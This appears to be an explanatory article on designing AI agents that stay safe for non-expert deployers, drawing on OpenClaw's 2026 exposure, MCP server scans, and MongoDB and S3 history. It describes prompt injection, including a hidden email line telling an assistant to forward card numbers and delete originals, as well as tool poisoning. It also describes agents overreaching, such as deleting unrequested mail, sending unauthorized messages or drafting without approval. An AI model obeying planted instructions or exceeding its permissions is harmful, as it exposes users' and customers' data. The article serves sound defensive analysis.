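# Designing AI agents that stay safe when the person deploying them is not an expert

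## What it means for safety not to depend on the deployer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, accounts and services as well as write text. When someone asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot writes a reply, but an agent can also search the mailbox for the invoice, write to the customer and enter the payment in a spreadsheet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

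The deployer is the person who installs, configures and runs the agent. In a company, the deployer and the user are usually different people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats them as separate layers of authority, in which the user asks for things and the deployer selects the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. With a personal agent, one person fills both roles and decides who may connect to the agent, which accounts and tools it gets, and which of its actions need approval.

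Safety does not depend on the deployer when someone who understands none of those settings ends up about as safe as a specialist. The simplest way to achieve this is to make the product secure by default, so that it is safe as shipped, without any action by the deployer. In October 2023, the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other national bodies published a joint *Overview* of secure software design, which asks manufacturers to switch on the most important protections in advance and at no extra charge. "The complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem," the agencies write. Pirch and colleagues take the same position on agents, arguing that nobody can reasonably expect the average user to know what the stricter settings imply. They tested four agents, using the recommended default settings wherever possible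 because a typical user would run those.

Under any design, some choices stay with the deployer rather than the maker, because the right permissions differ from person to person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, illustrates these differences with a rule, the same for every customer, that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants an agent to send those details anywhere. A design can change how much skill the deployer's choices take and how much harm a wrong one does.

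### Setting up an email assistant

In a hypothetical case, a florist with no technical training installs a personal AI assistant on her shop computer. She wants it to sort her mail, draft replies to customers and keep her delivery calendar, and she wants to send it instructions from her phone.

To take orders from the phone, the assistant has to accept messages from outside the computer. A component that Pirch and colleagues call the gateway receives these messages and filters them by who may talk to the agent, for instance with a list of approved accounts. Authentication, the check that whoever connects to an agent or service is who they claim to be, belongs here. Suppose the florist's phone will not connect, and a forum post advises her to open the program to the internet and switch the password off. If she does, her phone connects, but so can anyone else's. She now has an exposed instance,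 a running copy of a program that strangers can reach over the internet, though her screen looks the same as before. Many owners of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, ended up with exposed instances.

The florist must next give the assistant access to her mailbox. Google's list of Gmail permissions includes a narrow one, "Send email on your behalf", and a broad one that lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all of the account's mail. Google tells developers to request the broad permission only if their program needs to delete mail immediately and permanently. The florist's assistant never needs to do that, but its developer chooses which permission to request, and she sees the consent screen as a step towards a working product. If the developer requests the broad permission and she accepts, she makes an over-grant, which gives a permission the task does not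 need. An under-grant withholds one it does need. An under-grant is obvious at once because the assistant fails at something, whereas an over-grant can go unnoticed for years. A novice who learns from what goes wrong will therefore tend to grant too much. Professionals make this mistake too. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of the overly broad permissions that organisations grant.

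For the calendar, she adds a connector, a program written by a stranger that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Unless the connector runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks a program can access, it may be able to read whatever she can read on the shop computer. Makers sometimes leave the sandbox off for reasons that have little to do with risk. Pirch and colleagues found that Nanobot, a small open-source agent, ships with its sandbox disabled because the sandbox works only on Linux and its makers also want the agent to run on Windows and macOS.

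Last, she decides which actions need her approval. Agents usually ask for it with a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or deny one action before it runs. People who face many prompts pay less attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which overwhelmed users granted more than they should have. Some products therefore offer an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. A reviewer's performance is measured by its miss rate, the share of unauthorized actions it allows, and its false-block rate, the share of authorized actions it blocks.

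Even someone who reads the settings carefully can misunderstand them. When Michael and Roesner tried out the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, it offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", they saw it create an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. A draft is harmless enough, but the florist would have had every reason to expect the chatbot to ask first.

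Some weeks later an email arrives with a line of white text at the bottom, telling the assistant to forward every message that contains a card number and then delete the originals. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the owner. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. Authentication doesn't help, because the florist really did connect the mailbox. The damage depends on the settings she chose. If the assistant can only read mail and save drafts, and has no other way to send data out, the worst result is probably a strange draft. With the broad Gmail permission and "Always allow", it can forward the card numbers and erase the traces.

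The assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. If the user asks it to clear out old newsletters, it might delete order confirmations too. This is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for, and the same permissions determine how much harm it can do.

Better instructions would only partly help the florist. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe three barriers that a novice meets in sequence: not knowing that a risk exists, not knowing the remedy, and not being able to carry it out. Their answer is a plain-language guide and an add-on that audits the agent's settings and walks the owner through repairs. The add-on lowers all three barriers for people who install it. But they must already suspect that something is wrong to do so, and everyone else still faces the first barrier.

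There is some evidence that ordinary users run into trouble with an agent's settings. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. The labels recorded what the writer cared about, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got it. Relative to how often each part came up overall, the writers' concerns clustered on the conditions around a run, such as what it cost, what the agent could reach, when it had to ask and how the owner had installed it. Writers got what they cared about 67.7% of the time when posts described how well the agent did its task, but 10.7% of the time when they described exposure to risk. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample, and those who write about risk have usually encountered it, so the figures are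 better evidence of where trouble occurs than of how common it is.

### Three principles from 1975

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on guarding stored information against unauthorized use, lists eight design principles. Three of them apply directly to the florist's case.

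*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake that wrongly refuses access is safe and quickly found, while one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed. Suppose the assistant accepts instructions only from people on a list, and the florist forgets to add her bookkeeper. The bookkeeper complains the same day. If the assistant instead accepts instructions from everyone except people on a list, and the florist forgets to add a thief, the thief has no reason to report the mistake. The same reasoning applies to a product's default settings, which are the ones in force when the deployer changes nothing.

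*Least privilege* is the principle that a program gets only the permissions its present job needs. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, because a program cannot misuse a permission it does not have. The principle is harder to apply to agents. A conventional program follows steps its author fixed in advance, so somebody can work out which permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority. The agent may find out which file or service it needs only after it has looked at others, and two routes to the same goal can require different permissions. To prepare a report, for example, an agent could process the records on the user's own machine or send them to an outside service, which would disclose them to another company.

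*Psychological acceptability* requires that the interface be easy enough for people to apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine, and that it match their existing idea of safety. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors when they must translate their wishes into a very different language. The florist wants something like "answer customers, but never promise a discount", but the settings page offers her a switch for sending mail.

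These principles conflict. The most literal way to enforce least privilege is to grant the agent no permissions in advance and have it ask about every step, but the constant prompts lead to approval fatigue. A tired user can then approve actions that the design was meant to restrict.

### The competence gap

A simple calculation makes the dependence on skill visible. Let a configuration *c* be one complete set of choices, including the deployer's habits in answering prompts. Let *h(c)* be the average harm from running the agent under that configuration for some fixed period, and let *P(c|t)* be the probability that a deployer of type *t* ends up with it. The expected harm for that type of deployer is then

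H(t) = Σ P(c|t) × h(c), summed over all configurations c.

The competence gap is H(novice) − H(expert). It measures how much extra harm a person suffers for lack of expertise.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent can be either open to strangers, with a harm of 1, or closed, with a harm of 0. If the maker ships it open, 30% of novices and 95% of experts close it. If the maker ships it closed, 10% of novices and 2% of experts open it.

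| Invented example | Novices who run it open | Experts who run it open | Competence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open default | 70% | 5% | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Closed default | 10% | 2% | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 |

The change barely helps the experts, because most of them had already closed the agent themselves. Nearly all of the improvement goes to the novices, even though they know no more than they did before.

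The gap alone is not enough to judge an agent's safety. An agent with no tools has no gap, because neither a novice nor an expert can do anything with it, but it is also useless. The gap can also be small when harm is high for everyone. Suppose the closed configuration stops strangers but does nothing about hostile emails, so its harm is 0.3 instead of 0. Under the closed default, the novice's expected harm rises from 0.10 to 0.37 and the expert's from 0.02 to 0.314, yet the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.056.

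For these reasons, an evaluation has to report the harm to each group and the useful work completed alongside the gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent finishes 90 of every 100 tasks when open and 60 when closed. Novices then get an average of 81 tasks done under the open default and 63 under the closed one, so the safer default loses them 18 tasks. A florist whose assistant keeps failing has a reason to look for the switch, and the share of novices who open the closed version will rise above 10% if closing it loses them too many tasks.

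### Where a design can put safety

If the agent has only two configurations, open and closed, the gap equals the difference between the shares of novices and experts who run it open, multiplied by the difference in harm between the two configurations. A designer can reduce either factor, and has five ways to do it. A safe default protects people who never change the settings. An automated reviewer judges each action as it comes up, so the user doesn't have to make decisions that fatigue would make worse. With computed permissions, software derives the agent's access from the task, so the deployer doesn't have to guess what to allow. The agent can also refuse when the deployer, or someone posing as the deployer, tells it to weaken its own protections. A limit on damage, such as a sandbox, a spending cap or a backup that the agent cannot delete, keeps the loss small if the other protections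 fail.

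## OpenClaw: personal agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built the first version as a weekend project. He launched it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and had settled on OpenClaw by the end of that week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines. Within four months of its launch, the project had more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Zheng and colleagues call the fastest growth in the site's history.

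### What a stranger gains

OpenClaw's gateway runs on the owner's machine and connects the chat apps to the language model. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway sends the model the chat history, the agent's skills (add-on packages that add abilities) and the list of permitted tools. The agent can then write code and run programs on the machine. The gateway also serves a web control panel where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. The chat connections and the control panel share one port (a numbered entry point on the machine), which is 18789 by default.

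Anyone who gets through the gateway has the owner's powers. *Network exposure*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes the shared password or token as "effectively all-or-nothing operator access". If the gateway has no password, a stranger who finds the port can open the control panel and ask the agent to read a file, search the mailbox or run a command. OpenClaw also keeps WhatsApp credentials, login profiles for the model provider and transcripts of past sessions in a folder on the same disk. Until the owner replaces these credentials, a thief who has copied them can keep using the accounts, even after the agent is shut down.

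### The exposure of early 2026

By 27 January, the security firm Bitsight had found almost 1,000 copies of OpenClaw online since the start of the year. Cruz, reporting for the firm in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, wrote that the number it detected rose by 177% by the next day. Censys had found more than 21,000 by the end of the month. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, cites January scans that found over 900 gateways without authentication, leaking keys and conversation histories. Cruz also quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and saw attackers' first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the gateway.

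On 29 January the project released version 2026.1.29, which removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. The release also fixed a flaw that GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) described on 2 February. If an owner clicked a malicious link, the control panel connected to an address in the link and sent the owner's token there. The attacker could then change the agent's settings and run commands. Even gateways that accepted only local connections were vulnerable, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection.

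The counts kept rising in February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by 9 February the security firm SecurityScorecard had found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the corresponding number of copies as 40,214. Three days later, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) put the number at more than 135,000. For the end of March, longform.social attributes a count of 63,070 to Censys, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites roughly 500,000.

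| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by the title of the control panel's web page |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Bitsight, adding up distinct copies from daily scans of port 18789 |
| by 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, from a live scan that was still finding more |
| 12 February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as reported by Constantinescu |
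| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, by the way the program responds, as reported by longform.social |
| late March | about 500,000 | "live checks" cited in *ASTELD* |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each firm counted. Bitsight included every copy it saw over 13 days, even those that had since gone offline, but missed any that used another port. Censys searched for page titles containing the two older names, so it would have missed copies whose titles already used the new name. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses instead of copies gives a total about 29% lower.

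In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the firm's Jeremy Turner attributes the growth to adoption. That is surely part of it, but Constantinescu notes that the 135,000 was a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. Installations can hardly have multiplied within hours, so the scan was probably finding copies that were already there. The fall of about 53% that longform.social calculates between February and the end of March is weak evidence of improvement, because it compares counts from two firms that used different methods. The most precise safe estimate is tens of thousands of exposed installations.

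All these figures count copies that strangers could reach, including ones they may not have been able to use. Censys found that most of the copies it could see required a token. *ASTELD* describes about 15,000 of its 500,000 copies, or 3%, as directly exploitable through known flaws. But a token gave limited protection at the time. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a password as weak as the single letter "a".

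### Which default was in force

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default setting, according to the technology news site Techzine. The firm said OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces, so it accepted connections from every network the machine was on. It argued that such a powerful tool should accept connections only from programs on the same machine.

Ordinary installs of OpenClaw already accepted only local connections by default. Censys, describing the product as of 31 January, wrote that it listened locally unless configured otherwise and that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use. Cruz describes a setup menu where the owner had to choose wider network access. By mid-March at the latest, the project's configuration reference listed local-only as the default.

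A container is a packaged environment with its own private network, and Docker is the most widely used program for running one. The March record, OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, shows that the project's Docker image was also local-only "by default for security". Inside a container, this setting blocks connections even from the owner's computer, so people who followed the usual Docker steps couldn't reach their assistant. The project responded by documenting two workarounds, one of which was to listen on all interfaces with a password set.

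The project later made the wider setting the default for containers. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that containers had a separate default by May, and according to the current documentation, a gateway listens on all interfaces when it detects a container. SecurityScorecard's description therefore fits containers from some time in the spring, but not the ordinary installs of January and February. The firm may have been describing the project's ready-made Docker setup, but it is unclear which setting that setup used in the early weeks.

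### How the gateways came to be open

A scan can show that a port is open but not why, and none of these counts is broken down by cause. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and explicit user choice as causes, but gives no proportions. Ordinary installs were closed by default, so somebody probably had to change something to expose most of the first wave.

In Cruz's reconstruction, owners wanted to reach the assistant from anywhere, so they rented cheap servers and picked the wider setting. The control panel then didn't work, because browsers block its device check on an unencrypted connection. The error message suggested setting up a private network or, for those who had to stay unencrypted, turning on a setting called `allowInsecureAuth`. With that setting on, the panel skipped the device check and relied on the token alone.

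Other owners left the gateway local-only and put a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that accepts connections from outside and passes them on. Every connection then appeared to come from the gateway's own machine. This workaround was more dangerous because, before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's setup program offered to turn authentication off for local-only gateways, and switched to a token if the owner chose a wider setting. An owner could reasonably accept that offer, add a proxy a week later, and end up with an agent that obeyed anyone. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records the repairs, which began shortly before 2026.1.29 with stricter handling of connections that arrive through a proxy.

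Some deployers copied weak settings from a guide. The hosting company E2B published one, *openclaw gateway*, that turned on `allowInsecureAuth` and `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` and opened the gateway to the network. Its sample code used "my-gateway-token" as the token unless the reader chose another. Someone who pastes those lines changes the defaults without really deciding to.

The florist whose phone wouldn't connect is in the same position. A closed default protected people who used the assistant at their own desk, but it didn't work for people who wanted to reach the assistant from anywhere, as the product advertised.

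### The protections that ship now

The current gateway refuses connections unless authentication is set up. The setup program generates a random token even for local use, so the owner doesn't have to invent a password. A gateway set to listen beyond the local machine won't start without authentication. The gateway also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords in published examples. A mode without authentication has returned for local use, but the setup program doesn't offer it.

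Strangers who message the agent through a chat app face a separate check. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most chat channels send unknown senders a pairing code and don't process their messages until the owner approves them. In group chats, the agent responds only in groups on an approved list. A few workplace channels instead accept any member of the workspace.

The project has also removed one reason for weakening the gateway. The device check now works on unencrypted connections, so Cruz's users should no longer see the error that frustrated them. The `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` setting now has no effect, so anyone who follows E2B's old instructions keeps the device check. The project recommends encryption because an eavesdropper can still read the token on an unencrypted connection.

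Owners who have changed their settings can run `openclaw security audit`, which looks for missing or weak authentication, a gateway open to the network, chat groups that anyone can use, loose file permissions and settings that the project considers dangerous. According to the documentation, an automatic repair option closes open chat groups, tightens file permissions and hides sensitive data in logs. The documentation does not list closing an exposed gateway among these repairs, so the owner has to do that by hand. The audit also warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters, though the gateway's published rules don't forbid them.

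Even a deployer who accepts every default therefore still has to install updates. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), and the gateway's connections and the chat inputs accounted for more of them than any other part. *GHSA 93rg 2xm5 2p9v*, an entry in OSV's public database of flaws, describes a flaw that let outsiders read some of the control panel's configuration without a token, even when authentication was on. The project fixed it in version 2026.4.22, but such fixes protect only people who update. In February, 78% of the exposed copies that SecurityScorecard found still ran versions that predated the name OpenClaw, according to HEAL Security, and Cruz saw people installing new copies of Moltbot after its replacement was out.

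### Commands without approval

In the setup that the project's security guidance describes, the agent by default runs commands on the owner's machine without asking first. The project calls this permissive default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per gateway, and it assumes that person has already decided to let the agent act. On this view, a permission prompt only checks whether the owner meant what they said. The project doesn't regard prompts as a strong barrier, because a person approving a command can't see everything it will load and run. It recommends a sandbox to people who need a strong barrier. Approval fatigue is another argument against relying on prompts.

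The problem is prompt injection, in which someone other than the user gives the agent instructions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. OpenClaw does all three. The project acknowledges in its guidance that no setup is perfectly secure, and its maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past authentication, a policy or the sandbox.

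That is a coherent way to sort bug reports, but it leaves the novice with the largest remaining risk. The same guidance includes a stricter configuration that blocks command execution and file access and limits the agent to messaging. A specialist can paste it in and then restore tools one at a time, but a novice has no reason to look for it, especially since the *Security* page tells readers they are "in good shape" on the defaults. Zheng and colleagues cite a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

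### Should only experts install it?

Steinberger's own advice, which Cruz quotes, was that "most non-techies should not install this". He called the project unfinished and said he knew about its hazards. There is a fair argument for his advice. He was giving away a hobby project, and a developer who publishes an experiment isn't obliged to turn it into a finished product. Many people wanted OpenClaw because it could do nearly anything on their machine, and restrictions designed for beginners would take that away. If the dangerous configurations mainly cause harm when unskilled people use them, keeping those people from installing the product reduces harm without limiting anyone else.

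The advice kept few people away. The installer displays a stark warning, and Cruz describes users clicking through it to get the latest tool running. Influencers recommended putting the agent on a rented server while telling viewers that it had no guardrails. Zheng and colleagues describe non-technical users as a large and growing part of the community, but do not say what share they make up. A warning also relies on people judging their own competence, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the risks.

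Technical skill didn't reliably protect those who had it, which is a harder problem for the experts-only position. Setting up a reverse proxy takes more knowledge than changing a setting, and Cruz expects the effort to put off less experienced users. Yet this workaround could leave a gateway with no authentication. Some of the worst exposures probably belonged to people who could get around the default but didn't understand how it had protected them. Cruz also found copies on the networks of healthcare, finance and government organisations, which presumably employ people who would pass any reasonable test of expertise.

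Users' reports suggest that the problems go beyond networking. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) classified 521 weaknesses described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Access control failures, such as missing authentication or overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers didn't check whether each reported weakness was exploitable, so the percentage describes what people complain about.

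Other people also bear some of the risk. The florist's mailbox contains her customers' details, and Turner expects criminals to assemble hijacked agents into networks for attacking others. An owner can accept a danger to her own files, but not on behalf of the people who write to her. "For experts only" reasonably described OpenClaw in January 2026, but it fails as a safety measure because nothing in the download stops non-experts from using it.

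### Wrappers and guides

Another approach is to have someone else make the choices that require expertise. NVIDIA's NemoClaw packages OpenClaw with a sandbox and a policy that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. This limits the damage from a hijacked agent, which can misuse only what the sandbox lets it access. But the florist still has to decide whether to give the agent access to her mailbox. Once she connects it and permits sending, an attacker can use a malicious email to make the agent misuse that permission without leaving the sandbox.

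The guide by Zheng and colleagues takes the opposite route and tries to raise the owner's competence. Its add-on, Aegis4All, also enforces rules on the agent's behaviour, but it is an OpenClaw skill, so a novice has to find it among strangers' skills, some of which are malicious. The same paper reports an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, for malicious skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 0.69% were flagged by all three. A beginner can't be expected to choose well when the results of professional tools differ this much.

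### The same weakness in MCP servers

OpenClaw is a single product with an unusual history, but the connectors that agents use, called MCP servers, have the same weakness. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire public registry of these servers. The August 2026 snapshot held 21,643 servers, and he was able to scan the source code of 14,353 for known patterns of eight kinds of weakness.

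The most common problem by far was unauthenticated network exposure, which the scanner flagged in 1,373 servers (9.57%). It flagged a server if the code listened on all network interfaces, switched authentication off, or allowed any website to call the server through a visitor's browser. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 to be real. Adjusting the rate by that proportion gives about 6.8% (9.57% × 30/42), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4% to 7.9%. The scanner found no cases of tool poisoning, a much-discussed attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description, although a pattern scanner would miss a well-disguised case.

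Kraishan concludes that the weakness is common more because of defaults than because of attackers. The same few insecure lines recur across the flagged servers, and he describes them as the easiest option in the templates and frameworks that developers start from. The absence of obvious poisoning supports his conclusion. However, he did not compare servers built from safe and unsafe templates, so he inferred the role of defaults rather than measuring it. He also read code without contacting any running server, and a flagged program is not exposed if it runs behind a firewall. The 6.8% is therefore best read as the share of servers that would be open if run on a reachable machine.

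Developers wrote these servers, which is one more reason to doubt that expertise solves the problem. Users have little way of telling which servers are safe. A server's GitHub stars were almost unrelated to the number of weaknesses in it, and visible features such as popularity, age and licence together explained very little of where the serious weaknesses were. Checking a server before installing it is not enough either, because the server can change afterwards. 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed them. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, but a user cannot tell which.

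He proposes that frameworks accept only local connections by default and require an explicit decision to turn off authentication. OpenClaw already accepted only local connections by default in January 2026, but tens of thousands of copies still became reachable from the internet because their owners wanted to use the assistant from elsewhere. A local-only default is much more likely to stay in place for the many MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent that calls them, because it takes away nothing the user wants.

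## MongoDB and Amazon S3: what changed when the default changed

OpenClaw and most MCP servers are too new to show whether a safer default reduces harm over several years, but two older products, MongoDB and Amazon S3, have long enough records. MongoDB is a database program that people download and run on their own servers. Amazon S3 is a storage service that Amazon runs and customers rent. Strangers have copied or destroyed large amounts of data in both, and both companies eventually made their defaults safer.

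### How MongoDB databases came to be open

Early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from any network and required no password. This did little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented server with a public address it let anyone connect. Krebs on Security (2017) noted that strangers could browse, download, overwrite or delete such a database.

Roman Shtylman, a MongoDB user, asked for a safer default in February 2012. In July 2015, *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a blog post from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, reported nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open without authorization. By then, according to MongoDB's release notes, the official packages for the main families of Linux accepted only local connections from version 2.6 onwards, but every other build kept the open default.

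Even in those packages, the protection was a single line in a configuration file. A comment beside the line, preserved in MongoDB's issue tracker, told users to disable it if they wanted the database to listen on all interfaces. Anyone who upgraded the program but kept an older file without that line got the open setting.

By December 2015 the number of open databases had risen to at least 35,000, according to Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*. The most common version among them was the recent 3.0.7, but three of the top five belonged to the older 2.4 series. Shodan concluded from the prevalence of 3.0.7 that many people were switching off the safe default, though it also suspected old configuration files. Some owners may instead have installed a build that never had the safe default.

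### The ransom attacks of 2017

In early January 2017, an attacker calling himself Harak1r1 began connecting to open MongoDB databases, copying their contents and leaving a note demanding 0.2 bitcoin, then about $220. Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017) credits the discovery to Victor Gevers, a security tester who was warning owners about their exposed databases. Other attackers soon joined in. The number of hijacked databases rose from 200 to 27,000 in nine days, according to SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017). Later that month, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported a scan that found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom.

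Krebs on Security reported that virtually none of the victims who paid the ransom got their files back, partly because rival attackers kept replacing each other's ransom notes. Later research suggests that many attackers never had the data. In *All your (data)base are belong to us* (2025), van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues set up decoy databases running MySQL, another popular database program, and two groups attacked them. One group copied the first ten rows of each table before deleting everything, and the other copied nothing.

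Gevers and a fellow researcher said the databases attacked in 2017 were old installations on cloud hosting services. The safer packages had been available for more than two years, but they did not protect servers that had been set up earlier and left unchanged.

### What version 3.6 changed

MongoDB 3.6, released at the end of 2017, made every build accept only local connections by default. The maker set this default in the program itself, so upgrading made an older installation local-only unless its configuration file explicitly opened it to the network.

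The new version still didn't require a password. A fresh installation was safe because nobody outside the machine could reach it, and one option, `--bind_ip_all`, exposed it completely. Many owners need that option or something like it because, according to MongoDB's announcement, remote connections are necessary when the application and database run on different servers, when several machines hold copies of the data, or when the owner splits a large database across machines. The announcement refers readers to a security checklist before giving the option, but the release notes did not. Someone complained in MongoDB's issue tracker that readers who followed the release notes without first creating passwords could let strangers in.

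So the deployer still had to remember to set a password when allowing network access. OpenClaw's current gateway doesn't depend on the deployer remembering, because it won't start with network access on and no password set.

### How many databases are open now

| Date | Counted by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Shodan | nearly 30,000 open without authorization |
| December 2015 | Shodan | at least 35,000 open without authorization |
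| January 2017 | Rapid7 | about 56,000 found, half of them held to ransom |
| 29 December 2025 | Shadowserver | 78,725 reachable |
| January 2026 | Morag, with Shodan's data | over 200,000 reachable, of which 3,100 open without access control |

The January 2026 figures come from *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026). The number of open databases has fallen by about 91% from Shodan's count ten years earlier. Both counts use Shodan and similar definitions, so they are more comparable than most, although Shodan's scanning has surely changed since the first count.

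The number of reachable servers has not fallen. CyberInsider's *Over 87,000 MongoDB instances remain exposed to MongoBleed attacks* cites the lower recent figure, which comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a group that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. Even that figure is higher than Rapid7's count from 2017. Shadowserver describes scanning only MongoDB's usual port, which may explain part of the gap between its figure and Morag's total.

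Most reachable servers today therefore have some access control, though version 3.6 did not turn it on by default. The new default may still have helped indirectly, by keeping databases off the internet when their owners had never thought about networks. The servers still reachable would then mostly belong to people who had opened them on purpose and were more likely to have set a password. The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

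Meanwhile, leaving a database open has become more dangerous. Of Morag's 3,100 open servers, 1,416 (45.6%) had already lost their data and contained a ransom note. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports on a five-year study in which the Ransomnews Research Team found notes in 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB databases. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Morag's figure describes one moment and Ransomnews collected its cases over years. Attackers reached the decoys of van Liebergen and colleagues after 14 hours on average, which leaves a novice little time to notice a mistake.

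Open databases of other kinds also remained common. For *NoSQL Breakdown* (2020), Ferrari, Carminati and colleagues scanned 67,725,641 internet addresses at cloud providers between October 2019 and March 2020. They found 12,276 misconfigured NoSQL databases, the family to which MongoDB belongs, or about one for every 5,500 addresses. They also linked 742 websites to databases that anyone could write to, so an attacker might have been able to change what visitors saw. The scan took place two years after version 3.6, but it covered several products and has no matching scan from before the change, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new default.

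### Amazon S3: private by default, public by mistake

S3 customers keep their files in containers called buckets. Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of a web address, so anyone who guesses the name can request the contents. Some buckets are meant to be public because websites load pictures and downloads from them.

New buckets were already private before Amazon added the controls described below. Owners exposed them by granting access, either through a list of permitted users attached to a bucket or file, or through a policy for the whole bucket. The names of the options could mislead owners. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* explains that one group, "Authenticated User", sounds like the owner's colleagues but includes anyone with a free Amazon cloud account.

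Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, measured the result between February and June 2018. They collected about 8.8 million possible bucket names from dictionary words, web pages and internet address records, and found 240,461 existing buckets. They tested whether a stranger could read files in each bucket by requesting only the headers of up to 30 of them, and whether a stranger could write to it by trying to leave a text file that warned the owner.

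| What a stranger could do | Buckets | Share of the 240,461 |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 34,145 | 14.20% |
| Read at least some files | 27,492 | 11.43% |
| Add files | 6,599 | 2.74% |

Some buckets are public on purpose. More than half the files in the public buckets were JPEG pictures, many of which probably belonged on websites. But 249 of the readable buckets held files with the extension of a database dump, and 84 held files of a type that often stores encryption keys. It is hard to think of a good reason to give strangers write access. Continella and colleagues found 39 websites that loaded scripts, documents or other files from writable buckets, so an attacker could have replaced those files with malicious ones.

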